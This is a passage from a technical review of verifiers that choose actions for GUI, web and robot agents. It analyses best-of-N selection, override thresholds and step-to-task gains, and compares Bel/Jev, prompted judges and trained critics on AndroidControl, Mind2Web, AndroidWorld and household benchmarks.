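gain over one sample = p(1 − p)(2 × AUC − 1)

At p = 0.6, a verifier with an AUC of 0.75 adds 12 points and a perfect verifier adds 24. Any verifier with an AUC above 0.5 on that step therefore beats choosing a candidate at random, although it may not beat the greedy action.

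With many candidates, the result depends on the lower-left end of the curve, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts almost nothing. If L is the slope of the curve there, success approaches

Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

This is the earlier ceiling with L in place of t/f, so an L of 9 would give 93% success at p = 0.6. If some right actions score above every wrong one, success approaches 100%. If only wrong actions get the highest scores, L is zero and success eventually falls to zero.

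This can happen even with a good AUC. A verifier has an AUC of 0.90 if it gives its highest scores to a tenth of wrong actions, perhaps taps on prominent "Confirm" buttons, and ranks every right action above all the other wrong ones. With p = 0.6, each sample has a 4% chance of being one of the overrated actions, so best-of-N succeeds with probability 0.96^N − 0.36^N.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
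|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 79% | 84% | 72% | 52% | 7% |

Dorner and colleagues prove that extra samples can reduce success only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere as the false positive rate rises. In this example the curve starts flat, because the strictest thresholds accept only wrong actions, and then rises steeply. Even when the curve is concave, extra samples may stop improving success.

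Results with a few candidates are a poor guide to results with many. In one of Dorner and colleagues' tests on a maths question, several verifiers led to nearly the same success rate with up to three candidates, but their results diverged with more. *SWE-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for verifiers that choose among finished runs of a coding agent. One verifier raised the success rate steadily from 55.0% with one run to 68.2% with eight. Two others reached only 59.4% and 59.6%; one levelled off at about five runs, and the other fluctuated after three.

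Choosing the highest-scoring candidate beats a simple filter on some tasks but not others, so it has to be tested for each task. With the coding agent, Iyengar found that choosing the highest-scoring of two or more attempts beat filtering at every threshold tested. On mathematics, a score that combined several weak verifiers reached 86–93%, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On the science questions, picking the highest combined score gave about 43%, while a single judge call gave 46–49%.

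A selected answer with a given score may also be less likely to be right when it comes from a larger pool of candidates. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) proves that it is never more likely to be right if easier questions produce higher scores and answers with the same score are more often right on easier questions. In its data, answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were right 98.3% of the time on the easiest third of questions but 75.6% on the hardest third. A score threshold chosen with four candidates may therefore be too lenient with sixteen.

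### Wrong actions repaired and right actions broken

When an agent already has a greedy action, a verifier changes the outcome in only two cases. It can replace a wrong action with a right one, or a right action with a wrong one. Swapping one right action for another, or one wrong action for another, leaves the share of right steps unchanged. So

gain = share of steps repaired − share of steps broken

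Suppose the greedy action is right on 80 of 100 steps. If the verifier corrects 8 of the 20 wrong steps but replaces the right action with a wrong one on 4 of the other 80, the agent gets 84 steps right. If it makes that mistake on 8 steps instead of 4, the agent gets 80 right, the same as without the verifier.

Because right steps outnumber wrong ones, the verifier must break right steps at a much lower rate than it repairs wrong ones. If the greedy action is right 80% of the time, the repair rate must be more than four times the break rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times. The verifier in the example repairs 40% of wrong steps and breaks 5% of right ones. At those rates, it would lower the 95% policy's accuracy to about 92%. Upgrading the policy can therefore make a useful verifier harmful. An override rule is meant to prevent this by making the agent less likely to abandon its greedy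 action, which reduces both breaks and repairs.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing among sampled answers to text-only questions about cause and effect. The default was to take the most common answer, and the alternative was to use a verifier, a program that checked answers against formal rules. Across 576 sets of samples that contained a valid answer, the verifier corrected 197 of the default's wrong choices and replaced 54 of its correct ones with wrong answers, for a net gain of 25 percentage points.

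This count treats all wrong actions as equally bad. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) instead starts from each action's chance of leading to success:

gain over a random candidate = candidate opportunity − selection loss

Candidate opportunity is how far the best candidate exceeds the average one, and selection loss is how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best. Suppose taps A, B, C and D would lead to a correct booking 20%, 90%, 30% and 80% of the time. The average is 55%, so the opportunity is 35 points. Choosing D loses 10 of those points but is still 25 points better than a random choice. If the verifier chooses A, the loss is 70 points and the agent does 35 points worse than random.

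### How step gains add up over a task

Small improvements in accuracy per step can matter a lot over a long task. On a 20-step task, going from 95% to 97% accuracy per step raises the success rate from 36% to 54% if errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one. The gain would be different if either assumption were false.

| Assumption | Success at 95% per step | Success at 97% per step | Gain |
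|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 35.8% | 54.4% | 18.5 points |
| The agent repairs half its errors | 60.3% | 73.9% | 13.6 points |
| Errors cluster in half the tasks | 48.5% | 58.8% | 10.3 points |

In the last row, the agent gets 99% of steps right on easy tasks and 91% on hard ones, and the verifier raises accuracy only on the hard tasks, to 95%. At the same average accuracy, more tasks succeed when errors are clustered, because many of the errors fall in tasks that would have failed anyway. Clustering also means that many of the errors the verifier fixes are in tasks that still fail.

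An agent can fail to recover from a wrong step for the same reason it took that step. If a wrong tap leaves the screen unchanged, the policy will probably propose the same candidates again, and the verifier may make the same choice. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that in text generation, occasionally erasing part of the output and continuing from an earlier point can stop small verifier errors from growing as the output gets longer. An agent can do this only where it can return to an earlier state.

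### Using the verifier in training instead

A verifier too unreliable to choose actions may still be useful for training the policy. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *PRO-CUA* for agents that use websites. Their method has the current policy attempt tasks on live sites and saves the screens it reaches. The policy then proposes several new actions for each screen, which are not executed. A process reward model marks each action correct or incorrect from a screenshot that shows where it would land. Training makes the policy more likely to produce actions that scored above the average for their screen.

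When a verifier selects actions, one wrong preference makes the agent take the wrong action, whereas in training each verdict has only a small effect. Suppose a verifier approves the correct tap, B, 90% of the time and a wrong tap, C, 30% of the time. On one booking page, it might reject B and approve C, and the agent would set the wrong date. Over hundreds of similar pages, B would receive about three times as many approvals per attempt as C, so the training updates would favour B.

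He and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-VL-4B on screens from the same successful runs, using either GPT-5-mini or a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B as the reward model. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions, and the Qwen copy approved more than 70%. The resulting agents completed 36.8% and 36.6% of WebVoyager tasks, respectively, up from 27.5% before training. Rewarding only actions that matched the successful run gave 34.7%. The full method, which also learned from failed runs, reached 42.4%. On another benchmark, Online Mind2Web, it scored 28.8%, slightly below the matching rule's 29.9%.

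This shows that training can tolerate a difference in strictness, since comparing actions within a group cancels much of it. It doesn't show that the same reward models would have been poor selectors, because He and colleagues didn't test them in that role.

Hou used the same faulty checker in text-only mathematics both to select answers and to train a small model. With 10% of verdicts reversed at random, selection achieved 57% of the gain available from a perfect checker, while two training runs achieved 91% and 106%. In training, right answers still earn a higher average reward than wrong ones as long as fewer than half the verdicts are reversed at random. The training method also rescales rewards within each group, which removes most of the reversals' remaining effect.

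Systematic errors don't average out in this way. When Hou's checker tested only an answer's format, selection gained almost nothing, and training kept 16% and 30% of the possible gain. The model learned to produce well-formatted answers, many of them wrong. A verifier that always approves "Search" while the date is still wrong would likewise train the policy to repeat that mistake.

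## How do verifiers compare when they score the same candidates?

Published gains from verifiers are hard to compare because they usually come from different policies, candidates and tasks. A November 2026 study by Fan and colleagues removes most of these differences by giving several verifiers the same screens and the same candidate actions. Fan and colleagues checked every candidate against the recorded action, so their data contain both right and wrong actions from the same step, which the human-labelled benchmarks lack.

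The study was designed to introduce the team's own method, Bel, which comes first in nearly every test. This is a reason for caution about the size of Bel's lead, but less so about the comparisons among the other verifiers.

### Nine proposals per step

At each step, the policy supplies its greedy action and eight sampled actions. After merging duplicates, Bel copies the screenshot for each candidate and draws a translucent red circle where the action would land. The circle's radius is about 2.5% of the image's longer side. Actions without a position, such as scrolling or pressing a key, appear only as text beside an unmarked screenshot.

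The commercial model Jev then gives a probability to each of two answers: the decision is correct and should be executed, or it is wrong and should be revised. The probability of "correct" is the candidate's score. If p₀ is the greedy action's score and p* is the highest score, Bel abandons the greedy action only when

p₀ < τ and p* − p₀ ≥ m

The team tried 45 combinations of the threshold τ and the margin m on AndroidControl-High, a set of phone tasks, and kept the best one for each policy. For the main policy, a small screen agent called GUI-R1-3B, the best values were τ = 0.8 and m = 0, so a greedy action that scores below 0.8 is replaced if any other candidate scores higher.

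Changing the margin moved the average gain by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, while changing the threshold moved it by 2.3 to 3.3 points. All 45 combinations beat the greedy action on the five test sets not used for tuning. For GUI-R1-3B, thresholds tuned separately for each of those sets did no better than the ones from the phone tasks, so Bel's settings carried over to websites and desktops.

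### Step success with each selector

The main comparison covers 9,431 recorded steps in six test sets from phones, tablets, websites and desktops. A tap counts as right if its distance from the recorded point is within 14% of the screen's size. This is the same loose rule that can accept a neighbouring date on a phone calendar. Typed text counts as right if it overlaps enough with the recorded text. The table gives the average share of steps that each of three policies got right.

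| Selector | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy action | 60.7% | 65.4% | 46.7% |
| Majority vote of the nine proposals | 61.5% | 65.5% | 48.3% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 (trained) | 61.9% | 66.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (prompted) | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (prompted) | 62.8% | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| Bel | 65.4% | 68.2% | 58.8% |

The two prompted judges and GUI-Critic-R1 were given the same red circles as Jev and used the same override rule, with thresholds tuned on the same phone tasks. Bel improves GUI-R1-3B by 4.7 points, more than twice the gain from the best prompted judge, and its lead over every other selector in the table is statistically significant.

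The two prompted judges performed almost equally well, although one is about 30 times as large as the other. The method of scoring may explain this. The smaller judge's score came from the probability of "Yes", but the larger judge had to write a number from 0 to 100. It gave 56% of the candidates a score of exactly 95, and 82% a score of 85, 90, 95 or 100. Ties go to the earlier candidate, and the greedy action always comes first, so many of these ties left the greedy action in place. The comparison therefore can't show whether a larger judge would be better if its score also came from the probability of "Yes".

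Some of the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-3B comes from replacing badly formatted answers. Depending on the test set, 17% to 43% of this general-purpose model's greedy answers contained no action the evaluation script could read. Replacing those answers with the first well-formed candidate raised success from 46.7% to 50.4% without a verifier. On the steps where the greedy answer was well formed, Bel raised success from 58.5% to 65.1%, a gain of 6.6 points, compared with 12.1 points over all steps.

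With a much larger policy, Bel's advantage over voting almost disappeared. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right action in 67.8% of steps by itself and 73.0% with Bel. Region voting, which executes the click nearest the centre of the area covered by the most sampled clicks, reached 72.7%. The prompted judges, which examined every candidate on the screen, reached 71.9% and 71.5%, about the same as a majority vote at 71.8%.

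Better steps also led to slightly more tasks with no mistakes. On the full AndroidControl-High test set, GUI-R1-3B got every step right in 11.2% of tasks with Bel, up from 8.6% without it.

Step success could overrate a verifier that tends to avoid stopping, because it leaves out steps where the recorded action was to stop, wait, go back or press a key. These make up 888 of GUI-R1-3B's steps. As a result, a verifier gets credit for preventing a premature stop but isn't penalized for preventing a correct one. This matters because premature stopping was the most common mistake that Bel repaired on GUI-Odyssey's long phone tasks.

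Nothing in the available counts suggests that Bel did badly on the omitted steps. Across all 9,431 steps, Bel was the only selector in the table that was right on 115 and the only one that was wrong on 50. Without the omitted steps, those counts were 86 and 44.

### Which verifier ranks a right action first?

On many steps the verifier's choice makes no difference, because the candidates are all right or all wrong. Fan and colleagues therefore also looked only at steps with at least one of each. These are the results for GUI-R1-3B's candidates, with the calibration error computed over all of them:

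| Measure | Jev, as used in Bel | Qwen3-VL-8B judge | GUI-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidate ranked first | 67.6% | 62.1% | 49.0% |
| Right–wrong pairs in the right order | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Same, for pairs of different action types | 72.0% | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Even the best scorer ranked a wrong action first on about a third of the steps where the choice mattered. GUI-Critic-R1 ranked pairs of actions only slightly better than chance, and it did worst when comparing different types of action, such as a tap and a scroll.

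The verifiers' scores also have large calibration errors. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes a training method designed to make the model's probabilities match how often it is right. On these candidates, Jev's scores still differed from the observed share of right actions by 19 points on average, compared with 35 points for the Qwen3-VL-8B judge.

Within steps, Jev ordered 71.0% of GUI-R1-3B's pairs correctly and 69.5% of GUI-R1-7B's. Pooled figures are again misleading, because Jev's AUC over all the candidates in a test set was slightly higher for the larger policy, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the smaller one.

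GUI-Critic-R1 was built to diagnose and correct a single action, not to rank several, which may explain much of its poor result. Fan and colleagues used only the probability of "Correct" in its verdict and ignored its suggested corrections. The critic writes the verdict after its reasoning, which has largely settled the answer by then. On several steps illustrated in the paper, it scored nearly every candidate close to 1, so the scores did little to separate them. For all three policies, the tuning allowed GUI-Critic-R1 to replace the greedy action only when it scored that action below 0.10, so in effect it only flagged obvious errors.

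### What the red circle adds

Fan and colleagues tested how much of Bel's gain depends on drawing the action on the screenshot. They had Jev score GUI-R1-3B's candidates with three versions of the input. With the action as text and no screenshot, selection recovered a small part of the gain. Adding the screenshot but giving each tap as coordinates recovered more. Only drawing the tap on the screenshot produced the full gain, and its difference from each of the other versions was statistically significant.

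On the booking page, this might help because a circle shows which calendar square each tap lands on. Given only the coordinates of taps B and C, the verifier has to work out the squares before it can judge the date. The circle's appearance hardly matters. Halving or doubling its size, removing the fill or changing the colour to green gave gains of 4.4 to 4.9 points on the five held-out sets, compared with 4.6 for the standard mark.

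These results come from one scoring model and one policy, so they don't establish that every judge needs a drawn mark. They do show that a comparison of verifiers on the same candidates also needs to specify how those candidates are presented. Given the same tap and screenshot, a verifier that has to locate the tap from its coordinates will be at a disadvantage to one that sees it marked.

The team also tested Jev on GUI-Critic-Test, Wanyan and colleagues' collection of single steps labelled right or wrong. On the part with new instructions, a rule that uses only the type of action is 63.6% accurate, because some types of action are labelled wrong more often than others. GUI-Critic-R1's reported accuracy is 69.2%, which is 5.6 points higher.

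| What Jev received or answered | Accuracy on new instructions |
|---|---|
| Full input, asked for the verdict used in Bel | 73.5% |
| The same, without the history of past actions | 71.0% |
| The same, without the screenshot | 57.6% |
| Full input, asked "Is this decision correct?" | 59.9% |

The drop without the screenshot shows that Jev was using the image. The last row is more worrying because the two questions mean almost the same thing and Jev answered both in a single call. Both questions used a cut-off of 0.5, so the lower accuracy may partly reflect a change in strictness rather than a worse ranking. Still, accuracy differed by more than 13 points between the two questions, and one version did worse than the rule that uses only the action type.

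On a separate part of the test, with 428 steps from websites, Jev was 81.8% accurate. Without the screenshot, its accuracy fell to 70.8%. That was still higher than GUI-Critic-R1 (63.1%) and the proprietary models in Wanyan and colleagues' comparison (62.9% to 68.5%), all of which were given the screenshot. Many of these steps may be easy to judge from the text alone, or Jev's training may have included similar material.

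### Choosing elements on websites

Multimodal-Mind2Web contains recordings of people doing tasks on websites. Its scoring is much stricter than the 14% rule. The chosen point must lie inside the recorded element, the operation must be right, and any typed or selected value must match. Fan and colleagues tuned nothing on this dataset, so every selector kept its existing thresholds.

This comparison adds the critic from Wang and colleagues' GAIA project and GUI-Actor's click verifier, which uses its own published rule. The main table omits the GAIA critic because it was trained on data from the same collections as three of the six test sets.

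| Selector | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy action | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (prompted) | 46.0% | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (prompted) | 41.1% | 49.3% | 23.6% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 (trained) | 39.3% | 48.5% | 26.6% |
| GAIA critic (trained) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 30.8% |
| GUI-Actor's verifier (trained) | 35.9% | 45.3% | 26.6% |
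| Bel | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Perfect choice | 63.2% | 68.1% | 38.2% |

The prompted Qwen3-VL-8B judge raised GUI-R1-3B's success by eight points, about a third of the gain possible from always choosing the best candidate. Bel achieved about half of that possible gain. For the better GUI-R1-7B policy, the prompted judge gained less than two points and did no better than a majority vote.

The trained verifiers gave very mixed results. The GAIA critic, trained mainly on phone tasks, performed about as well as the prompted 8B judge on these websites, slightly worse with one policy and better with the other two. The test can't isolate the effect of training, because the critic is built on Qwen2.5-VL, while the judge uses the newer Qwen3-VL.

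GUI-Actor's verifier made both GUI-R1 policies worse, though it helped the weak Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It evaluates only click locations and gives any typing or selecting action a score of zero. When Fan and colleagues extended it to those actions, success with GUI-R1-3B fell further, to 35.2%. Wang and colleagues had already criticised the verifier's training on random click locations, which they thought imitated real agents poorly.

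With a strong policy, the verifier again did only slightly better than voting. On these websites, Bel raised Qwen3-VL-235B's step success from 56.9% to 60.9%, and region voting raised it to 60.7%.

### Pointing for a robot

The team next tested the verifiers on camera images instead of screens. In robot pointing, a model receives an instruction such as "Place the teapot on the stove" and picks a point in the image where the robot should act. The answer is right if the point lies in the target region. Bel and the Qwen3-VL-8B judge received each candidate point marked with the same kind of circle, and both kept the thresholds tuned for GUI-R1-3B on phone tasks.

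| Test sets | Policy | Greedy point | Qwen3-VL-8B judge | Bel | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets, 722 images | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 50.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.9% | 25.2% | 35.9% | 58.0% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.6% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 70.2% |
| | Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.1% | 52.2% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
| Two more sets, 2,346 images | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.6% | 33.6% | 46.4% | 66.1% |
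| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 42.8% | 59.0% | 79.2% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3% | 53.1% | 62.6% | 84.0% |

The prompted judge helped only the weakest policy and lowered the success of every other, even though the candidates included a correct point in many more cases than the greedy choice got right. On the two additional sets, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's success by 6.2 points. That policy and the judge are the same model, so a model can point to the right place and then, as judge, choose a worse answer.

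Nearly all of that loss came from one set, Part-Afford, which asks which part of a tool a robot should grasp. There the judge lowered success from 59.3% to 52.1%. On the other set, Point-It-Out, the judge made almost no difference (59.5% and 59.0%). So changing from screens to camera images doesn't always make this judge harmful, and its effect also depends on the type of question.

The thresholds also made the judge riskier for good policies. On the phone tasks, the judge had done best with no upper limit on the greedy action's score, so it could replace any greedy point whenever another point scored higher. Bel could replace only greedy points that scored below 0.8. Bel improved all four policies, although its 2.2-point gain for Qwen3-VL-8B on the first five sets could be due to chance.

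### Live runs

Recorded steps don't show what happens after an agent leaves the recorded path, so Fan and colleagues also ran agents on emulated phones. They used the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 92 short web-page exercises from MiniWoB++, with three runs of each. The policies were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and the verifiers again used the thresholds tuned for GUI-R1-3B. In these runs, the candidates don't stay the same across selectors, because each choice changes the next screen.

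Bel significantly raised task success over the greedy action in all four combinations of policy and benchmark. It also beat majority voting in each:

| Policy and benchmark | Bel's lead over voting, 95% interval | Steps Bel changed | Steps the 8B judge changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 6.6 to 13.5 points | 51% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniWoB++ | 5.4 to 15.6 points | 39% | 44% |
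| Qwen3-VL-8B, AndroidWorld | 2.9 to 11.5 points | 23% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniWoB++ | 0.7 to 10.1 points | 27% | 42% |

Bel also finished ahead of the prompted 8B judge in all four settings, but the difference was significant only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MiniWoB++, at 6.5 points. The live runs therefore give stronger evidence that selection helps than that Jev is the better selector. The team added the third run of each task after analysing the first two, which weakens the results that were only narrowly significant, such as the one whose interval begins at 0.7.

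Many of the changes kept an agent from stopping. In one MiniWoB++ exercise, the policy was about to tap "Submit" before ticking a word it had to select. Jev gave that tap a low score, the agent ticked the word first, and the run succeeded. When the greedy action would have ended the task and another candidate was available, Bel picked an action that continued the task between 76% and 92% of the time. Final task success reflects both the stops that were prevented and those that were wrongly delayed, so these runs measure effects that the step scores miss.

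Bel could still choose only from the candidate actions it was given. With Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld, there were 248 steps where the greedy action was to end the task. On 154 of them, every sampled action was also to end it, so Bel had no better action to choose if the task was unfinished.

### Did the other verifiers have a fair chance?

Bel's design gave Jev several advantages. The team wrote six questions for Jev and used the development set to choose which one would provide the score. The Qwen3-VL judges each got only one question, which began with nearly the same words as the question on which Jev's accuracy fell to 59.9%. Testing several questions might have helped the judges too.

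The verifiers also received images of different sizes. GUI-Critic-R1 received at most 602,112 pixels per image, the limit in its original release. For a phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that is about half as many as Jev received. The Qwen3-VL-8B judge had an advantage over Jev on the six main sets because it received the screenshots at full size.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest general model in the selection tests. Its step success on GUI-Odyssey was 41.5%, compared with 44.4% for Bel, and it cost about 40 times as much as Bel. However, Sonnet wrote its score as a number and was no longer among the strongest models by November 2026, so these results can't show how well the best prompted judges would now perform.

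Jev is the hardest part of the comparison to interpret. Fan and colleagues trained no models themselves, and little is public about how Jev's maker trained it. Almeida, the company's founder, calls the method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and lists judging and verifying among the model's uses. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), the company had published no model card, weights or public benchmark scores by September 2026. The article also cites a warning in Jev's documentation that the model could not count or compare dates, which is a serious weakness for a verifier on a booking page.

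TypeSafe AI's *Jev* is the release post for version 1.14, the version in Bel. This version offers image input as an experimental feature that the company won't vouch for in production. The company says it doesn't train on users' queries, but these sources don't show whether the training data included labelled screen actions or the recordings behind the test sets.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the scores follow the image by adding a grey border to 1,372 screenshots, which moved every target. Bel's gain on those phone tasks fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 points, so Jev probably hadn't just memorised coordinates. But a model trained on thousands of similar screens with right and wrong taps would also pass this test, so Bel's lead doesn't show that prompting works better than training.

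## Does a prompted judge help on unfamiliar household tasks?

Fan and colleagues could not separate the effect of training from differences between the underlying models. Singhi and colleagues avoided this problem on household tasks by using the same small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for every role in VeGAS, their method for choosing an agent's next step. They fine-tuned one copy to propose actions and another to verify them, and also tested an unmodified copy prompted to verify actions. The prompted judge did not improve performance on either of their two benchmarks, while the trained verifier improved it on both.

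### How the test tasks differ from the training tasks

LangR is a set of tasks in Habitat 2.0, a simulator of furnished homes. The agent has up to 32 steps to find, carry and place objects. The test contains eight categories of 100 instructions each. Four categories reword goals from training, and the other four change the task, for example by asking for three objects when every training task involved at most two.

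EB-ALFRED has 300 tasks, divided into six groups of 50, and uses another simulator, AI2-THOR. Some instructions refer to objects indirectly, for example by calling a refrigerator "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days". Others identify objects by colour, shape or position, add irrelevant detail, or require more than 15 steps.

EB-ALFRED mainly tests the agent on unfamiliar instructions. Singhi and colleagues describe both benchmarks as placing the agent in unfamiliar rooms, but their supplement traces the EB-ALFRED tasks to the "valid seen" part of the older ALFRED benchmark, whose rooms also appear in ALFRED's training data.

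### Training on mistakes written by another model

The policy's training data consisted of about 10,000 successful LangR runs by an existing agent and about 6,500 expert demonstrations from ALFRED. OpenAI's o3 added written reasoning before each action, and the policy learned to produce both the reasoning and the action.

The verifier also had to be trained on wrong actions, so the team gave o3 about 4,500 of the LangR runs and the ALFRED demonstrations and had it write a failed version of each. They prompted it for mistakes an agent might really make, such as picking up an orange instead of an apple, trying to put food in a closed microwave, or washing an object and then leaving it in the sink. For every action in the successful and failed runs, o3 also wrote an explanation and a verdict. The final training set had equal numbers of right and wrong actions.

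An action gets a "yes" if it advances the task, even if the agent's reasoning is mistaken. In one example, the agent has to move a cleanser but plans to move a bowl. Going to the kitchen counter gets a "yes", because the cleanser could be there too, but picking up the bowl gets a "no". In another, the agent carries a wine bottle that it has mistaken for a vase. Its search for a table gets a "no", although the same search would be right if it were carrying the vase. The verifier therefore has to consider the history.

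At each step of the test, the verifier chose among 16 candidate actions by averaging five verdicts on each. The agent without a verifier took its greedy action.

### Success with each verifier

On LangR, the prompted judge left most categories almost unchanged:

| Change from training | Example | Policy alone | Prompted judge | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same request in new words | 98% | 98% | 99% |
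| Referring expressions | "Yellow curved fruit" for a banana | 59% | 48% | 62% |
| Context | "Sports object" for a ball | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Irrelevant text | Extra details that don't affect the task | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| Novel objects | A familiar object in a new kind of instruction | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Multiple rearrangements | Three objects to move instead of two | 64% | 65% | 82% |
| Multiple objects | Every object of a certain kind | 25% | 30% | 34% |
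| Conditional instructions | Move the apple if the fridge is open, otherwise the orange | 42% | 40% | 48% |
| Average | | 65% | 64% | 71% |

The trained verifier adds about 46 successes in 800 tasks. Nearly two-fifths of that gain comes from tasks with three objects to move, and the other categories improve by four points on average. The prompted judge's slight loss comes mainly from an 11-point drop on referring expressions. Without that category, the judge's average would be slightly above the policy's.

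For EB-ALFRED, the team repeated the whole comparison with Google's Gemma-3-4B in all three roles:

| Task group | Qwen policy | With prompted judge | With trained verifier | Gemma policy | With prompted judge | With trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62% | 64% | 67% | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Common sense | 40% | 41% | 46% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Complex instructions | 58% | 53% | 62% | 56% | 61% | 67% |
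| Long horizon | 22% | 24% | 34% | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| Spatial | 34% | 35% | 43% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Visual appearance | 48% | 46% | 41% | 56% | 49% | 53% |
| Average | 44% | 44% | 49% | 48% | 48% | 51% |

The averages follow the same pattern for both model families, but the Gemma gain is only nine or ten tasks out of 300 and could be chance. The paper's error margins describe variation between three runs on the same tasks, so they don't cover the luck of which tasks were in the test. (Singhi and colleagues' project page lists the Gemma policy at 38%, which makes the gain look like 13 points. The scores in that row match those of a different agent in the paper.)

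Results for individual task groups are less consistent. The trained Qwen verifier raised success on long tasks from 22% to 34%, while the trained Gemma verifier lowered it from 28% to 25%. Visual appearance is the only group in which every verifier did worse than the policy alone. The trained Qwen verifier lowered success there from 48% to 41%, a loss of three or four tasks.

The prompted judge may still have ranked actions better than chance. It chose among random samples from the policy, which may be worse on average than the policy's greedy action, so a judge with some skill could make up the difference and only match the policy. Singhi and colleagues don't report how well a random pick performs or how accurate the judge's verdicts were, so their results don't settle whether it beat chance. They did compare the trained verifier with a majority vote that used the same total number of model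 calls. The verifier gained more from extra calls, so its advantage did not come from sampling alone.

### Right actions among the candidates

The prompted judge failed even though most candidate sets included a right action. On LangR, o3 found at least one right action in 68% of sets of two candidates, 79% of sets of four and 89% of sets of ten.

If every step were equally hard and every sample independent, the figure for two candidates would imply about 90% for four and more than 99% for ten. The actual figures rise more slowly, which suggests that wrong proposals are concentrated on certain steps, where sampling more candidates helps little.

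The figures also depend on o3's judgement. If o3 sometimes approves wrong actions, a larger set gives it more chances to do so, which inflates coverage. o3 may also have counted harmless actions, such as looking in an empty place, as wrong, since a policy that finishes 65% of its tasks is unlikely to make a serious mistake on a large share of steps.

### Larger policies that the verifier had never met

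Singhi and colleagues next paired the trained Qwen verifier with three much larger policies on EB-ALFRED. These policies worked from instructions alone, and the verifier had not been trained on their actions.

| Policy | Alone | With the trained 3B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30% | 38% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 24% | 35% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19% | 23% |

A small trained verifier can therefore help a policy with about 20 times as many parameters. But all three policies were worse at these tasks than the fine-tuned 3B policy, which reached 44% without a verifier. The verifier was trained on ALFRED demonstrations, so it probably supplied task knowledge that the larger models lacked. The result doesn't show that the verifier could correct a policy with more task knowledge than its own.

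Success on the visual appearance tasks rose with all three policies. For example, it rose from 32% to 47% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The drop in success with the trained verifier on these tasks therefore depends on the policy, and may have occurred because the fine-tuned policy already made better choices there.

### Does the verifier need to see the room?

The trained verifier did almost as well without the camera image, perhaps because the policy's written reasoning describes the scene. Some of Singhi and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. In one, the agent was about to put down a bowl it wasn't holding. The verifier rejected the action because the agent had earlier failed to pick something up, but the policy had already written that it had not found the bowl.

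Other mistakes are also visible without the reasoning. When the instruction asks for a sports object and the action is "pick sponge", the error is clear from those words alone. The team tested the verifier without the image, but not with the image and without the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the verifier relies on the policy's reasoning or simply compares the instruction with the action.

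The training data may encourage both habits. The prompt told o3 to start each mistake with the agent misinterpreting the task, so that the reasoning and the action agree. An agent that will pick up the wrong object therefore usually names that object in its reasoning. The verifier can learn to catch such errors from the text, but it gets little training in catching a false description of the room.

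Suppose the agent has to fetch a ball, writes "I can see the ball on the counter" and proposes picking it up, but the counter holds only an apple. The instruction, reasoning and action all agree, so nothing in a text-only verifier's input reveals the mistake. The multimodal verifier also receives an image of the scene, but these benchmarks give little evidence that it would use the image. If it relies on the agent's description instead, it will make the same error and the check will add no protection.

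### Do larger prompted judges do better?

The prompted judges in VeGAS had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. These models could not improve the policy with the prompts used, but that doesn't establish that prompting must fail. On screen-based tasks, V-Droid finished none with an untrained 8B verifier but about a third with GPT-4, and Fan and colleagues' prompted judges improved several policies.

Singhi and colleagues also did not test o3 as the live judge, although they trained their verifier on its verdicts. When the cheaper Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote the training data instead, the verifier still raised LangR success to 69%. Both models can evidently write useful verdicts, but they had a successful run to refer to, and judging a new step without one is harder.

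*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested larger prompted judges on household tasks, but only in text. The judges read action sequences that people had produced in TEACh, another collection of simulated housework, and flagged unnecessary, contradictory or missing steps.

| Judge | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
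|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
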